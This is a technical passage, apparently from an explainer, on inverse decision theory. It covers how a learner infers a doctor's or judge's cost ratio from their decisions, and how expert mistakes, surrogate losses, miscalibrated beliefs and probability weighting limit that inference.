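Laidlaw and Russell illustrate this with a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so we learn nothing about the official's loss function from the decision. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials may disagree. Suppose the chance of infection is 15 percent. An official who would accept 19 needless quarantines to avoid one missed infection has c = 0.05 and quarantines the traveller. An official who would accept only about two has c = 0.3 and lets the traveller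 go.

Their other example is a criminal trial. Any juror would convict a defendant who has confessed and faces irrefutable evidence, but jurors may disagree when the evidence is circumstantial. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person (a false positive) is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one has c = 0.91, and a juror who thinks it is twice as bad has c = 0.67. Only the second would convict a defendant who is 80 percent likely to be guilty, so that case would distinguish the two jurors.

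A defendant who is 50 percent likely to be guilty would not, because both jurors would acquit. So the most informative cases aren't always the most uncertain ones. They are the ones with a q near the expert's threshold, which may be far from 0.5. (A learner who can choose the cases can take advantage of this.)

In medicine, a more accurate test moves patients' probabilities towards 0 and 1, which usually leaves fewer patients near the threshold. The doctor then makes better decisions, but the learner needs more decisions to estimate c.

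Some uncertainty isn't always enough, either. In the earlier example, where every patient had a q below 0.1 or above 0.9, more such patients wouldn't have helped. Real tests can leave similar gaps. Laidlaw and Russell note that early work on IDT dealt with doctors who decide using a few yes-or-no tests. Three such tests have eight possible combined results, so q takes at most eight values. If two neighbouring values are 0.04 and 0.15, and the doctor treats at 0.15 but not at 0.04, the cost ratio could be anything from 5.7 to 24.

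### The same condition in economics

In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, the economists Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) had already worked out exactly when c is identifiable. They consider a forecaster who always announces the forecast with the lowest expected loss, and an observer who knows the probabilities the forecaster used. If the forecast is about a yes-or-no event, this is the basic IDT problem. A given c is identifiable only if the probabilities come arbitrarily close to it from both sides. To be sure of identifying c whatever its value, the observer needs probabilities that come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. To tell two particular forecasters apart, the observer needs only one probability between their thresholds. Laidlaw and Russell's results add how many decisions are needed.

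Lieli and Stinchcombe also show that identification can fail more deeply when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two doctors grade an illness as 1, 2 or 3, with these costs for confusing one grade with another:

| | Grades 1 and 2 | Grades 2 and 3 | Grades 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second doctor | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The doctors disagree about which confusion between neighbouring grades is worse, yet they always give the same answers. For both, the loss for confusing grades 1 and 3 is the sum of the losses for confusing 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. Changing the answer from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the loss by the first of these amounts if the true grade is 2 or 3, and raises it by the same amount if the true grade is 1. So the change lowers the expected loss whenever grade 1 has a probability below one half, however large that amount is. The same argument applies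 to changing the answer from 2 to 3. Both doctors therefore choose the median grade, and no set of patients could reveal the difference between their loss functions.

Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that such cases make up a vanishingly small part of the class of continuous loss functions that penalise every error. Any two of the other losses in this class lead to different forecasts in some situation, unless they differ only in scale and baseline. But to identify all of these losses, the observer may need to see an enormous variety of probability distributions, including ones that rule out some outcomes. The exceptions, though rare in the mathematical sense, also include the absolute size of the error, one of the most common loss functions in forecasting.

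A follow-up, *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions* (Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz, 2019), examines whether restricting the forecaster's answers helps identify the loss. It studies a family of losses, including squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean. Free forecasts can't distinguish between these losses because they all lead the forecaster to announce the mean. But the mean may not be a possible outcome, and if the forecaster has to announce one, as when an analyst must say "buy", "hold" or "sell", different losses in the family can lead to different answers. The restriction doesn't help with losses for which the best forecast is the median or another fixed quantile, which also limits what economists can infer from published forecasts.

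Adding an option for the expert is less of a problem than adding an outcome. The language models that Yamin and colleagues tested could make a diagnosis, rule it out or defer, so there were three costs and two ratios to estimate. Suppose an expert assigns a cost of 1 to a false positive, 9 to a false negative and 0.5 to deferring. If there is no randomness in the decisions, this expert rules out the illness when q is below about 0.06, diagnoses it when q is above 0.5, and defers in between. The lower threshold determines the ratio of the cost of deferring to that of a false negative, and the upper threshold determines its ratio to that of a false positive. The learner can recover both ratios, but needs patients near both thresholds.

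### When the expert sees more than the learner

So far the learner has known everything the expert knew about each case. Lieli and Stinchcombe show that the learner can still narrow c to a range when the expert has extra information, such as how ill a patient looks. For each group of patients that the learner can distinguish, it needs to know only the share who are ill and the share the doctor treats.

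Suppose 10 percent of one group are having heart attacks and the doctor treats 40 percent of the group. The doctor treats only patients with a q of at least c, so the share of treated patients who are ill must be at least c. If c were above 0.25, more than 10 percent of the group would be ill, so c is at most 0.25.

In another group, 50 percent are ill and the doctor treats 45 percent. Even if everyone the doctor treats is ill, 5 percent of the group must be ill and untreated. The untreated patients make up 55 percent of the group, so their average risk is at least 9 percent. Since each has a q below c, c must be above 0.09. Together, the two groups put the cost ratio between 3 and about 10.

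In general, if a share p of a group is ill and the doctor treats a share Q, then c lies between (p − Q)/(1 − Q) and p/Q. The argument relies on the doctor's probabilities being correct given the extra information.

### IDT as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve from a series of their actions. It usually models the person as an agent in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and can influence the next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the state and has to act on beliefs about it.

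Laidlaw and Russell show that IDT is a very small problem of the second kind. It has two hidden states, heart attack and no heart attack, and two actions, treating and not treating. The reward is the negative of the loss. The doctor's decision about one patient doesn't affect the next patient's condition, so the doctor doesn't need to plan ahead.

The doctor's belief about the hidden state is q, and each decision shows whether the threshold is above or below q. Every new value of q therefore adds a constraint on c. If the doctor could see the state, q could only be 0 or 1, and the decisions would show only that c is between 0 and 1, which the learner already knew.

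IDT shows that hidden states can reduce ambiguity about the loss, because an uncertain agent has to make trade-offs that a fully informed agent never faces. This may be surprising, because IRL is already ambiguous when the agent can see everything: many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. According to Laidlaw and Russell, earlier researchers who applied IRL to hidden states remarked that this ambiguity, together with the heavy computation such problems require, made the task very difficult. IDT doesn't address the computation, since the doctor has no planning to do. The learner benefits when the patient's condition is hidden from the doctor. If the doctor's information is hidden from the learner, however, the learner can only find a range for c, as in the previous example.

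Laidlaw and Russell expect their findings to carry over to sequences of decisions, but leave this to future work. There is reason for caution, because the ambiguity of rewards is still a basic problem in research on sequential choices in both economics and machine learning, according to Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme example of a reward that is the same for every action in every state, which is consistent with any behaviour. The reasonableness conditions rule this out in IDT.

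Potential shaping creates a subtler ambiguity. It adds a bonus for being in a state and subtracts the bonus the agent can expect in the next state. Over a whole sequence the bonuses cancel on average, except for the one in the starting state. The agent can't influence that one, so its behaviour stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, with a standard model of a slightly random agent, behaviour identifies rewards only up to shaping and changes to rewards in situations that never arise. In a problem with one step, only the starting bonus is left, and like the baseline of a column in the doctor's table of losses, it doesn't affect any decision. With many steps, shaping can also move rewards from one time to another, so the learner can determine much less.

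Researchers have reduced this ambiguity by observing the same agent in different environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for the same kind of agent, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to the future. In IDT the patients provide this variety, because each new value of q gives the doctor a new pair of gambles.

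A doctor who treats one patient over several days also holds many different beliefs during that time, which might help a learner in the same way. But the doctor's earlier choices partly determine those later beliefs, and the value of each choice depends on what happens afterward, so a single decision no longer puts a simple bound on a single number.

The results for hidden states and long sequences are less encouraging than those for IDT. Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that observed behaviour can't fully identify such a problem in general. The learner can recover the remaining rewards and how the hidden state changes if it already knows the agent's initial belief, the number of hidden states, the discount factor, the distribution of random influences on the rewards, and the rewards for one reference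 action. The first two aren't needed when the state is visible. This result doesn't contradict Laidlaw and Russell's, because the learner has a harder task than the one in IDT, which already knows D. But it means hidden states don't automatically make preferences easier to infer once decisions affect one another.

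## What if the expert makes systematic mistakes?

So far, the doctor has made the best possible use of everything in the patient's record, but real doctors overlook things. If a doctor never looks at one of the tests, the resulting mistakes follow a pattern, so they don't average out as the learner sees more decisions. A learner who allows for every kind of mistake can't infer c, because some kind of mistake could reconcile almost any c with the decisions. Laidlaw and Russell therefore study one kind, in which the expert picks the rule with the lowest expected loss for c, but only from a restricted hypothesis class. This class is the set of decision rules that the expert is able or willing to consider, and it may not include the best rule overall.

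One example is a doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate. The class then contains every rule that depends only on those two measurements. This doctor still weighs the errors by c and knows how often patients with a given blood pressure and heart rate are having heart attacks, but can't distinguish patients who differ only in other ways.

### A doctor who reads one test out of two

Suppose each patient has a heart trace and a blood test, each either positive or negative, and the four combinations of results are equally common.

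| Heart trace | Blood test | q, using both tests | Risk given the trace alone | Risk given the blood test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| negative | positive | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| positive | negative | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| positive | positive | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A doctor who ignores the blood test can distinguish only two kinds of patient. Those with a negative trace have an average risk of (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06, and those with a positive trace have an average risk of (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40. If this doctor treats everyone with a positive trace and nobody else, c is above 0.06 and at most 0.40, so the cost ratio could be anything from 1.5 to about 16.

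A learner who assumes that the doctor read both tests gets a narrower range. The doctor treated patients with a q of 0.20 and didn't treat patients with a q of 0.10, so the learner concludes that c is between 0.10 and 0.20 and the cost ratio between 4 and 9. This is false precision, and the learner can't detect it from the decisions, because any threshold in that range fits all of them.

Suppose this doctor's c is really 0.3, which the learner has ruled out. Treating only the patients who are positive on both tests would then lower the expected loss from 0.111 to 0.086 per patient. The learner will never suggest this change, because it estimated c by looking for the values that make the doctor's current rule the best one.

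A doctor who ignores the heart trace leaves more evidence of the mistake. If c is between 0.11 and 0.35, a doctor who reads only the blood test treats the patients whose blood test is positive and sends the others home. Some of the treated patients have a q of 0.10, while some of those sent home have a q of 0.20. No threshold on q fits both decisions, so the learner can detect that something is wrong. A mistake can be detected this way only if the doctor treats some patients but not others who are at higher risk.

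### A replacement for q

If the learner knows that the doctor reads only the trace, it can use the method from the optimal case, replacing q with the risk given the trace alone. Laidlaw and Russell extend this to other kinds of restriction. They define the induced posterior probability, q_H(x), as the value of c at which the best rule in the hypothesis class H switches from treating patient x to not treating them. This is q(x) if the expert can use any rule, and the probability of illness given the features the expert uses if the expert uses only some of them.

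The definition makes sense only if each patient has a single switching point, with treatment below it and no treatment above. To guarantee this, Laidlaw and Russell require the class to be monotone after the learner discards any rule that isn't the best for some c. Of any two different rules in a monotone class, one treats everyone the other treats, plus some more patients. Rules that compare the same score with different cut-offs form a monotone class, because lowering the cut-off only adds patients.

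A doctor who had to choose between two fixed protocols might break the condition. Suppose one protocol treats everyone with chest pain, and the other treats everyone with an abnormal trace, a smaller group at higher risk. A doctor with a low c might choose the chest pain protocol, and a doctor with a higher c, who worries more about unnecessary treatment, might choose the trace protocol. The second doctor would then treat patients with an abnormal trace and no pain, whom the first would send home.

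The induced posterior needn't equal any patient's actual risk. Suppose a doctor ranks patients by how severe their chest pain is and chooses only the cut-off. Patients with no pain, mild pain and severe pain are equally common, and their risks are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20. Treating a patient with risk q lowers the expected loss by q − c. A doctor with c = 0.22 would like to treat only the patients with mild pain, but no cut-off does that. The doctor treats both mild and severe pain, because treating the two groups together lowers the expected loss whenever c is below their average risk of 0.25. If c were above 0.25, the doctor would treat neither group, so both have an induced posterior of 0.25.

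Theorem 4.7 replaces q with the induced posterior q_H in the earlier result for an optimal expert. If the learner knows the class, log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε) decisions are still enough, but p_c is now the density of patients whose induced posterior is near c. In the example with two tests, no patient has an induced posterior between 0.06 and 0.40, so the range never narrows.

The doctor's ignorance can even help the learner. If the full record always settles the diagnosis, the learner can't infer anything about c from the decisions of a doctor who reads all of it. But a doctor who reads only half the record is still unsure about some cases, and a learner who knows which half the doctor read can learn about c from the decisions in those cases.

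### Two doctors who can't be told apart

Often the learner suspects that a doctor is ignoring something but doesn't know what. Laidlaw and Russell represent this with a family of hypothesis classes. The doctor uses the best rule from one class, and the learner doesn't know which class. One family has a class for every subset of the features. Another has a class for every way of weighting the features in a sum, which covers doctors who give some signs too much weight and others too little.

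Lemma D.3 shows how this can defeat the learner. Every patient has two test scores, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Half of the patients have two negative scores and half have two positive scores. Within each half, the scores are independent and spread evenly. The probability of illness is

- 2/3 + (2/15)x₁ + (8/15)x₂ when both scores are negative
- 1/3 + (8/15)x₁ + (2/15)x₂ when both scores are positive

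A doctor who looks only at x₁ must average over x₂, whose mean is −1/2 when x₁ is negative and 1/2 when x₁ is positive. The risk given x₁ is therefore 2/5 + (2/15)x₁ below zero and 2/5 + (8/15)x₁ above it. It rises with x₁ and equals 2/5 at zero, so a doctor with c = 2/5 treats the patients whose x₁ is at least zero.

The same calculation for x₂ gives 3/5 + (8/15)x₂ below zero and 3/5 + (2/15)x₂ above it. A doctor who looks only at x₂ and has c = 3/5 therefore treats the patients whose x₂ is at least zero. Since the two scores always have the same sign, the two doctors treat the same people. Yet the doctor who uses x₁ thinks a missed heart attack is 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while the doctor who uses x₂ thinks the unnecessary treatment is 1.5 times as bad. However many decisions a learner is given, its estimate of c will be off by at least 0.1 at least half the time for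 one of the two doctors.

The learner can tell that the doctor is making mistakes, because the doctor treats patients when both scores are just above zero and the true risk is about 1/3, but not when both are just below zero and the risk is about 2/3. No value of c fits that pattern for someone who uses both scores. But the learner can't tell which score the doctor is ignoring, because that would require patients whose scores have opposite signs, and this population has none.

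### How similar can the alternatives be?

The match between these two doctors is a coincidence that depends on their exact values of c. If c for the doctor who uses x₁ rose from 0.40 to 0.48, that doctor's cut-off would move from 0 to 0.15, and every rule based on x₂ would classify at least 7.5 percent of patients differently from that doctor.

Laidlaw and Russell exclude such coincidences with a condition called MD-smoothness, where MD stands for minimum disagreement. The minimum disagreement between a doctor's rule and another class is the share of patients on which the doctor's rule differs from the closest rule in that class, counting only rules that are best for some c. The family is α-MD-smooth if moving the doctor's parameter from c to any other value c′ multiplies the minimum disagreement with any other class by at most 1 + α|c′ − c|. If another class matches the doctor perfectly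 at c, the minimum disagreement is zero there, so it must also be zero at every other c′. In the example, it jumps from 0 to 7.5 percent, so no α satisfies the condition.

Laidlaw and Russell admit that the condition isn't very intuitive. It is also hard to check, because the learner has to work out from D how each candidate doctor would decide at values of c it never observes.

Theorem 4.10 says that, under this condition, the learner can still estimate c without knowing the class. It can choose any class, and any c, whose best rule reproduces all the decisions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of decisions that is enough is

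(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

Here d is the VC dimension of all the candidate rules taken together, or an upper bound on it. The VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is the largest number of patients for whom the rules could produce every possible combination of decisions. The theorem also requires enough patients at every distance up to ε from c.

Halving ε now roughly quadruples the number of decisions the learner needs once the 1/ε² term dominates, whereas it only doubled the number when the learner knew the class. In the proof, the square comes from comparing two small groups of patients. If c rose by about ε, the doctor would stop treating a group whose average risk is close to c, perhaps a share p_c·ε of all patients. The doctor that the learner has reconstructed would also stop treating a small group, whose average risk is close to the learner's estimate of c. The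 estimate is accurate if the two groups have nearly the same average risk, so the learner needs them to consist of nearly the same patients. In groups this small, a mismatch of only a share p_c·ε² of all patients is enough to shift the average risk by about ε, and ruling out such a mismatch takes about 1/(p_c·ε²) decisions.

Theorem D.1 shows that some problems are this hard by giving a case in which any method needs on the order of log(1/δ)/(p_c·ε²) decisions. The case involves two doctors who score patients slightly differently. When ε and p_c are both 0.05, one doctor has c = 0.50 and the other has c ≈ 0.64, but they disagree about only one patient in 400. Halving ε to 0.025 changes the values of c to 0.50 and about 0.58, and the doctors then disagree about one patient in 1,600. In the corresponding example with optimal experts, halving ε only halved the rate of disagreement, from one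 patient in 200 to one in 400.

Theorem D.2 describes problems in which any method that uses fewer than about √d/(p_c·ε) decisions has at least a 1 in 160 chance of estimating c with an error of ε or more. So a larger set of possible flaws does make the learner's task harder, but this bound grows with √d, while the number of decisions in Theorem 4.10 grows with d. Laidlaw and Russell leave the exact rate as an open problem.

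### Looking for the ignored features

The results are more encouraging when the doctor uses only a few features. Suppose the record has n features and the doctor uses s of them, but the learner doesn't know which ones or how many. In Lemma E.1, the learner picks the smallest set of features that can explain every decision. The d in Theorem 4.10 then becomes roughly s·log n, which grows much faster with s than with n. For a fixed s, going from 100 to 16,000 features in the record only about doubles d.

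This works because each set of features allows few patterns of decisions. Once the learner has fixed the set, it can vary only a threshold on one probability, so m patients allow at most m + 1 patterns. There are also at most (n + 1)^s sets of s or fewer features, far fewer than the 2^n sets of any size.

MD-smoothness still has to hold, and Lemma E.2 gives a sufficient condition for it. Every other set of features must either imply the same probabilities as the doctor's set or lead to decisions that differ from the doctor's on at least a fixed share ζ of patients. The density of patients at any level of risk, as the doctor judges it, must also stay below some limit M. MD-smoothness then holds with α = M/ζ.

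Exact duplicates are harmless, because it doesn't matter which of two lab reports with the same information the doctor reads, but near-duplicates cause trouble. If M = 2 and another set of features disagrees with the doctor on only 1 percent of patients, then α = 200. For ε = 0.05, α/ε is 4,000, ten times as large as 1/ε². Medical records contain many near-duplicate measurements, so this may be the usual situation.

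### Why "nearly optimal" is too vague

Laidlaw and Russell show in Lemma C.1 that c can be impossible to identify if we assume only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the lowest possible, without saying what the mistakes are.

Suppose q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the doctor switches to treating at 0.15. If the doctor is optimal, c is 0.15. But if c were 0.10 or 0.20, the rule's expected loss would be less than 3 percent above the minimum, because the rule would err only on patients for whom treating and not treating have similar expected losses. A learner who knows only that the doctor is within 3 percent of the minimum can't exclude any cost ratio from 4 to 9, even with unlimited data.

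In Lemma C.1, one expert has c = 1/2 − ε and the other has c = 1/2 + ε, but both switch decisions at q = 1/2 − ε. This is optimal for the expert with the lower c, and it adds very little to the other's expected loss if few patients have q between the two values. For any standard of "nearly optimal" the learner sets, there is a population of patients for which both experts meet it. With ε just below 1/4, their values of c are close to 0.25 and 0.75.

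Near-optimality still limits c to a range, which can be narrow in a population with many doubtful patients. But a large mistake that the learner can describe may do less harm than a small one that it can't. In the example with two tests, the doctor with c = 0.3 who ignored the blood test had an expected loss 29 percent above the minimum. If the heart trace gave a continuous reading instead of a positive or negative result, a learner that accounted for the ignored test could still find that doctor's c to any desired precision.

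### Experts trained on a substitute loss

The expert may be a computer program, and programs seldom minimise misclassification loss directly, because it jumps whenever a decision changes and so is hard to minimise. A typical program gives each patient a score, treats those with a score of at least zero, and chooses the scores to minimise a smoother surrogate loss. If the program optimises something other than its stated loss, a learner might infer the wrong c.

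According to Lemma F.1, using a surrogate loss does no harm if the program can assign any score to each set of observations. The surrogate must be convex and strictly increasing around zero, and it must weight healthy patients by c and ill ones by 1 − c. The logistic, hinge and squared losses all qualify. If a patient's q is above c, the weight pulling the score up, (1 − c)q, is larger than the weight pushing it down, c(1 − q), so the best score isn't negative. The program and an expert who minimises the true loss therefore treat the same patients, apart from those exactly at the threshold.

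The argument fails for a restricted class, because the program can no longer adjust each patient's score separately. Suppose three equally common groups have test readings of 0, 1 and 10 and risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. A program with c = 0.5 has to score patients with a straight line, which it fits by least squares. The extreme reading of 10 flattens the line, so the program estimates the three risks as about 0.30, 0.37 and 1.02. It therefore treats only the group with a reading of 10, although another straight line would have let it treat the group with a risk of 0.6 as well. A learner who assumes that the program minimised its true loss within the class concludes that c is above 0.6.

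Laidlaw and Russell therefore extend their results to surrogate losses for optimal experts but not for experts limited to a restricted class of functions. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), which is about when a program should hand a case to an expert, makes the same criticism of the standard guarantee for surrogate losses. The guarantee covers all possible functions, so it can be uninformative about a program that can use only some of them.

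### Systematic mistakes or random ones?

The main alternative is to assume that experts make random mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that the doctor treats a patient is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(q − c)))

where a higher β means more consistent decisions. The doctor is most erratic when q is close to c and seldom makes an expensive mistake. Yamin and colleagues used a model of this type to estimate the costs behind language models' diagnoses. It has a practical advantage over the restricted-class model, which assumes that the doctor follows a rule without any slips. One stray decision can leave no c that fits, whereas the Boltzmann model treats it as noise.

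However, the Boltzmann model also treats systematic mistakes as noise. For example, the doctor who reads only the blood test could have a c anywhere between 0.11 and 0.35, but the Boltzmann model, fitted to many of this doctor's decisions, gives a c of about 0.20 whatever the true value. The fitted model also implies that the doctor treats 34 percent of the patients with a q of 0.10 and half of those with a q of 0.20, when the doctor actually treats all of the first group and none of the second. A learner who saw several patients with the same results would notice that the doctor always makes the same decision for them, which is evidence against random error.

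Laidlaw and Russell add that random error is a strange explanation for mistakes in obvious cases, since no one expects a doctor to randomly turn away patients who are clearly having heart attacks. The model just fitted implies that this happens to about 1 in 220 such patients. When every case is clear, a doctor can only make random slips or be consistently wrong, and neither seems realistic. In doubtful cases, a doctor can also ignore evidence or give it the wrong weight.

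Other researchers have criticised the Boltzmann model for similar reasons. The model is standard in training AI systems on human preferences, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's preferences as uniform noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model doesn't describe limited reasoning either, because a perfect Boltzmann agent needs perfect estimates of how good each option is. A doctor would need to know q exactly to err at the rate the formula gives.

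Errors from inattention can look random even though they depend heavily on the case. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who choose between pairs of options and notice some differences more easily than others. If they split evenly, the options may be equally good, or the difference may be hard to see. In one example, the majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet the standard random-error model ranks the second-best option first, because people notice its advantage over the worst option much more easily than they notice the best option's advantage. A learner who sees only the choices can't separate what people value from what they notice. Similarly, if doctors treat half of the patients of some type, those patients may be close to the threshold, or the doctors may often miss the sign that matters.

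Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found some direct evidence that doctors use too little of the record. They analysed 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital, where doctors had to decide whom to test for a heart attack, and fitted a series of statistical models of risk, from simple to complex. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, but the one that best matched the doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger model predicted which tests would come back positive but not whom the doctors tested. Of the high-risk patients whom the doctors did not test, 74.2 percent were in the fifth of patients whose risk the simple model understated the most.

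Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the variables they did use. This is close to Laidlaw and Russell's doctor, who ignores some features and uses the rest well. But the evidence is about doctors as a group, and each doctor may ignore different things. The 49 variables don't identify a hypothesis class either. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that when variables are correlated, their method's choice among them is somewhat arbitrary, so they draw conclusions only from the number of variables. A learner trying to find the doctor's hypothesis class would face the problem of near-duplicates.

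*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* uses small decision trees to approximate how each examiner classified scans of the parotid, a salivary gland. The trees relied mostly on the patient's tumour history and the boundary of the lesion. The paper is also careful not to conclude that the examiners reasoned that way. Several sets of features can lead to similar decisions, and they can imply different values of c, as they do for the two doctors in Lemma D.3.

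Sometimes the learner knows the class because a hospital chose it. *The power of simplicity* describes a Michigan hospital that sent about 90 percent of its chest pain patients to the coronary care unit, although only about 25 percent needed it. Doctors disliked the first remedy, a chart of some 50 probabilities, and two researchers replaced it with a decision tree with three questions, the first of which is whether the heart trace shows a particular anomaly. A learner could then say exactly what information the rule uses. But as with any rule based on a few yes-or-no tests, the learner may only be able to narrow c to a wide range.

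The least plausible assumption in the restricted-class model is that the doctor chooses the best rule within the class. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that, among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. A doctor in Laidlaw and Russell's model can give chest pain too much weight, but must then choose the best cut-off for the distorted score, which requires knowing how often patients with each score are ill. A doctor who gives chest pain too much weight probably also overestimates how dangerous it is, and would therefore treat too many patients with chest pain. A learner using this model could mistake the overestimate for a lower c.

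## What if the learner does not know what the expert believes?

Basic IDT assumes that the expert's beliefs match D. A doctor who overestimates the danger of chest pain violates that assumption, so the point at which the doctor switches from one decision to the other reflects mistaken beliefs as well as losses.

Suppose that when a patient's true risk is q, the doctor believes it is b(q), where b rises with q. The doctor treats when b(q) is at least c. If the doctor starts treating at a true risk of t, a learner who knows D concludes that c = t, but the correct answer is c = b(t). The learner can infer t from the decisions but learns nothing about b. If t is 0.05, the doctor might have accurate beliefs and consider a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or might mistake a 5 percent risk for a 50 percent risk and consider the two errors equally bad. Observing more decisions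 would only help the learner estimate t more precisely.

The learner doesn't need to know all of b, though, only the doctor's belief about patients at the switch. If the doctor overestimates the odds of illness for those patients by a factor of k, the learner overestimates the cost ratio by the same factor.

### Whose probability is wrong?

Sometimes the doctor judges the risk correctly and the learner's model is wrong. If patients at the point where the doctor's decision switches have a true risk of 0.10 but the learner's model estimates 0.05, the learner reports a cost ratio of 19 instead of 9. This is the easiest mistake to correct, because the learner can check the model against patient outcomes without knowing anything about the doctor.

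Outcome records can't correct the error if the doctor is miscalibrated, meaning that patients given a 10 percent risk are ill more or less often than that. The records show how often patients were ill, not what the doctor expected. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) discusses experiments in which people guessed which of two cages a sample came from. If people make no random errors, a continuous range of wrong beliefs leads to the same guesses as applying Bayes' rule perfectly. Random errors can help distinguish these beliefs, because their frequency depends on how strongly a person favours one cage. But a person with accurate beliefs who often errs at random can be hard to tell from a person with biased beliefs.

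The doctor may also know something the learner doesn't. Suppose a group of patients has a risk of 0.20 according to the records, but the doctor can see that a third of them look grey. Those who look grey have a risk of 0.50, and the rest have a risk of 0.05. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats only the ones who look grey. The learner sees the doctor send home most patients with a recorded risk of 0.20, and may wrongly conclude that c is above 0.20. Lieli and Stinchcombe's range, which allows for any private information, includes every c up to 0.60. It contains the true value but is too wide to be very informative.

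Finally, the learner may lack the outcomes needed to estimate q. Suppose a judge decides whether to detain a defendant before trial based on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Court records show whether released defendants appeared, but nobody learns whether detained defendants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and private information makes it worse. If judges detain people who seem unreliable in the courtroom, a model trained on released defendants underestimates the risk of detained defendants, even when their records look the same. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds in this case. To get exact answers, it assumes that among people with the same record, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. A judge with useful private information would violate that assumption.

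### A doctor who overweights small risks

A doctor can know every risk correctly and still not use it as expected utility theory prescribes. In prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose, people multiply each loss by a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability p. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. This gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 5 percent risk has a weight of about 0.11, and a 95 percent risk has a weight of about 0.85.

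If correct decisions have no loss, treating has a weighted loss of w(1 − q)·c and not treating has a weighted loss of w(q)·(1 − c). The doctor therefore treats when

w(q)/w(1 − q) ≥ c/(1 − c)

The two weights have the same denominator, which cancels, so the left side is the odds of illness, q/(1 − q), raised to the power 0.69. If the doctor switches at q = 0.05, the odds are 1 to 19 and the cost ratio is 19^0.69, or about 7.6. A learner who assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss would infer a ratio of 19 instead.

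| Risk at which the doctor starts treating | Cost ratio the learner infers | Cost ratio with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 14.7 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 7.6 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The learner makes no error if the doctor considers the two mistakes equally bad. Otherwise, it exaggerates the imbalance between them, and it exaggerates large imbalances the most.

With weighting, the four costs also no longer reduce to the single number c. The two doctors in the first section had different cost tables but the same c of 0.1, so they made the same decisions. With weighting, the first would start treating at a risk of about 4.0 percent and the second at about 4.2 percent. The thresholds differ because the second doctor assigns a loss of 2 to every treatment, and a certain loss gets its full weight, while the first doctor's loss from treatment is uncertain and gets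 a weight slightly below its probability.

Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to future work. The learner can't tell from the decisions whether a doctor weights probabilities in this way, because a doctor with a ratio of 7.6 who does treats the same patients as a doctor with a ratio of 19 who doesn't. The learner also can't simply apply the 0.69 as a correction, since it comes from choices between monetary gambles and may not fit doctors.

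### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't infer a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes every bias. Even a learner with perfect knowledge of the behaviour can't separate the two, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour regardless.

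Here are three explanations of a doctor who treats whenever q is at least 0.05:

- The doctor wants nothing and follows the rule regardless.
- The doctor wants only to follow this rule, and succeeds.
- The doctor wants only to break this rule, but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

These explanations are absurd, but they are simple and fit the decisions perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an explanation's planner on its rewards reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations above are only slightly longer than that description, so they are among the simplest available. Simplicity can't even distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. Flipping the sign of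 the rewards and making the planner pursue the opposite of its rewards takes only a little extra code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

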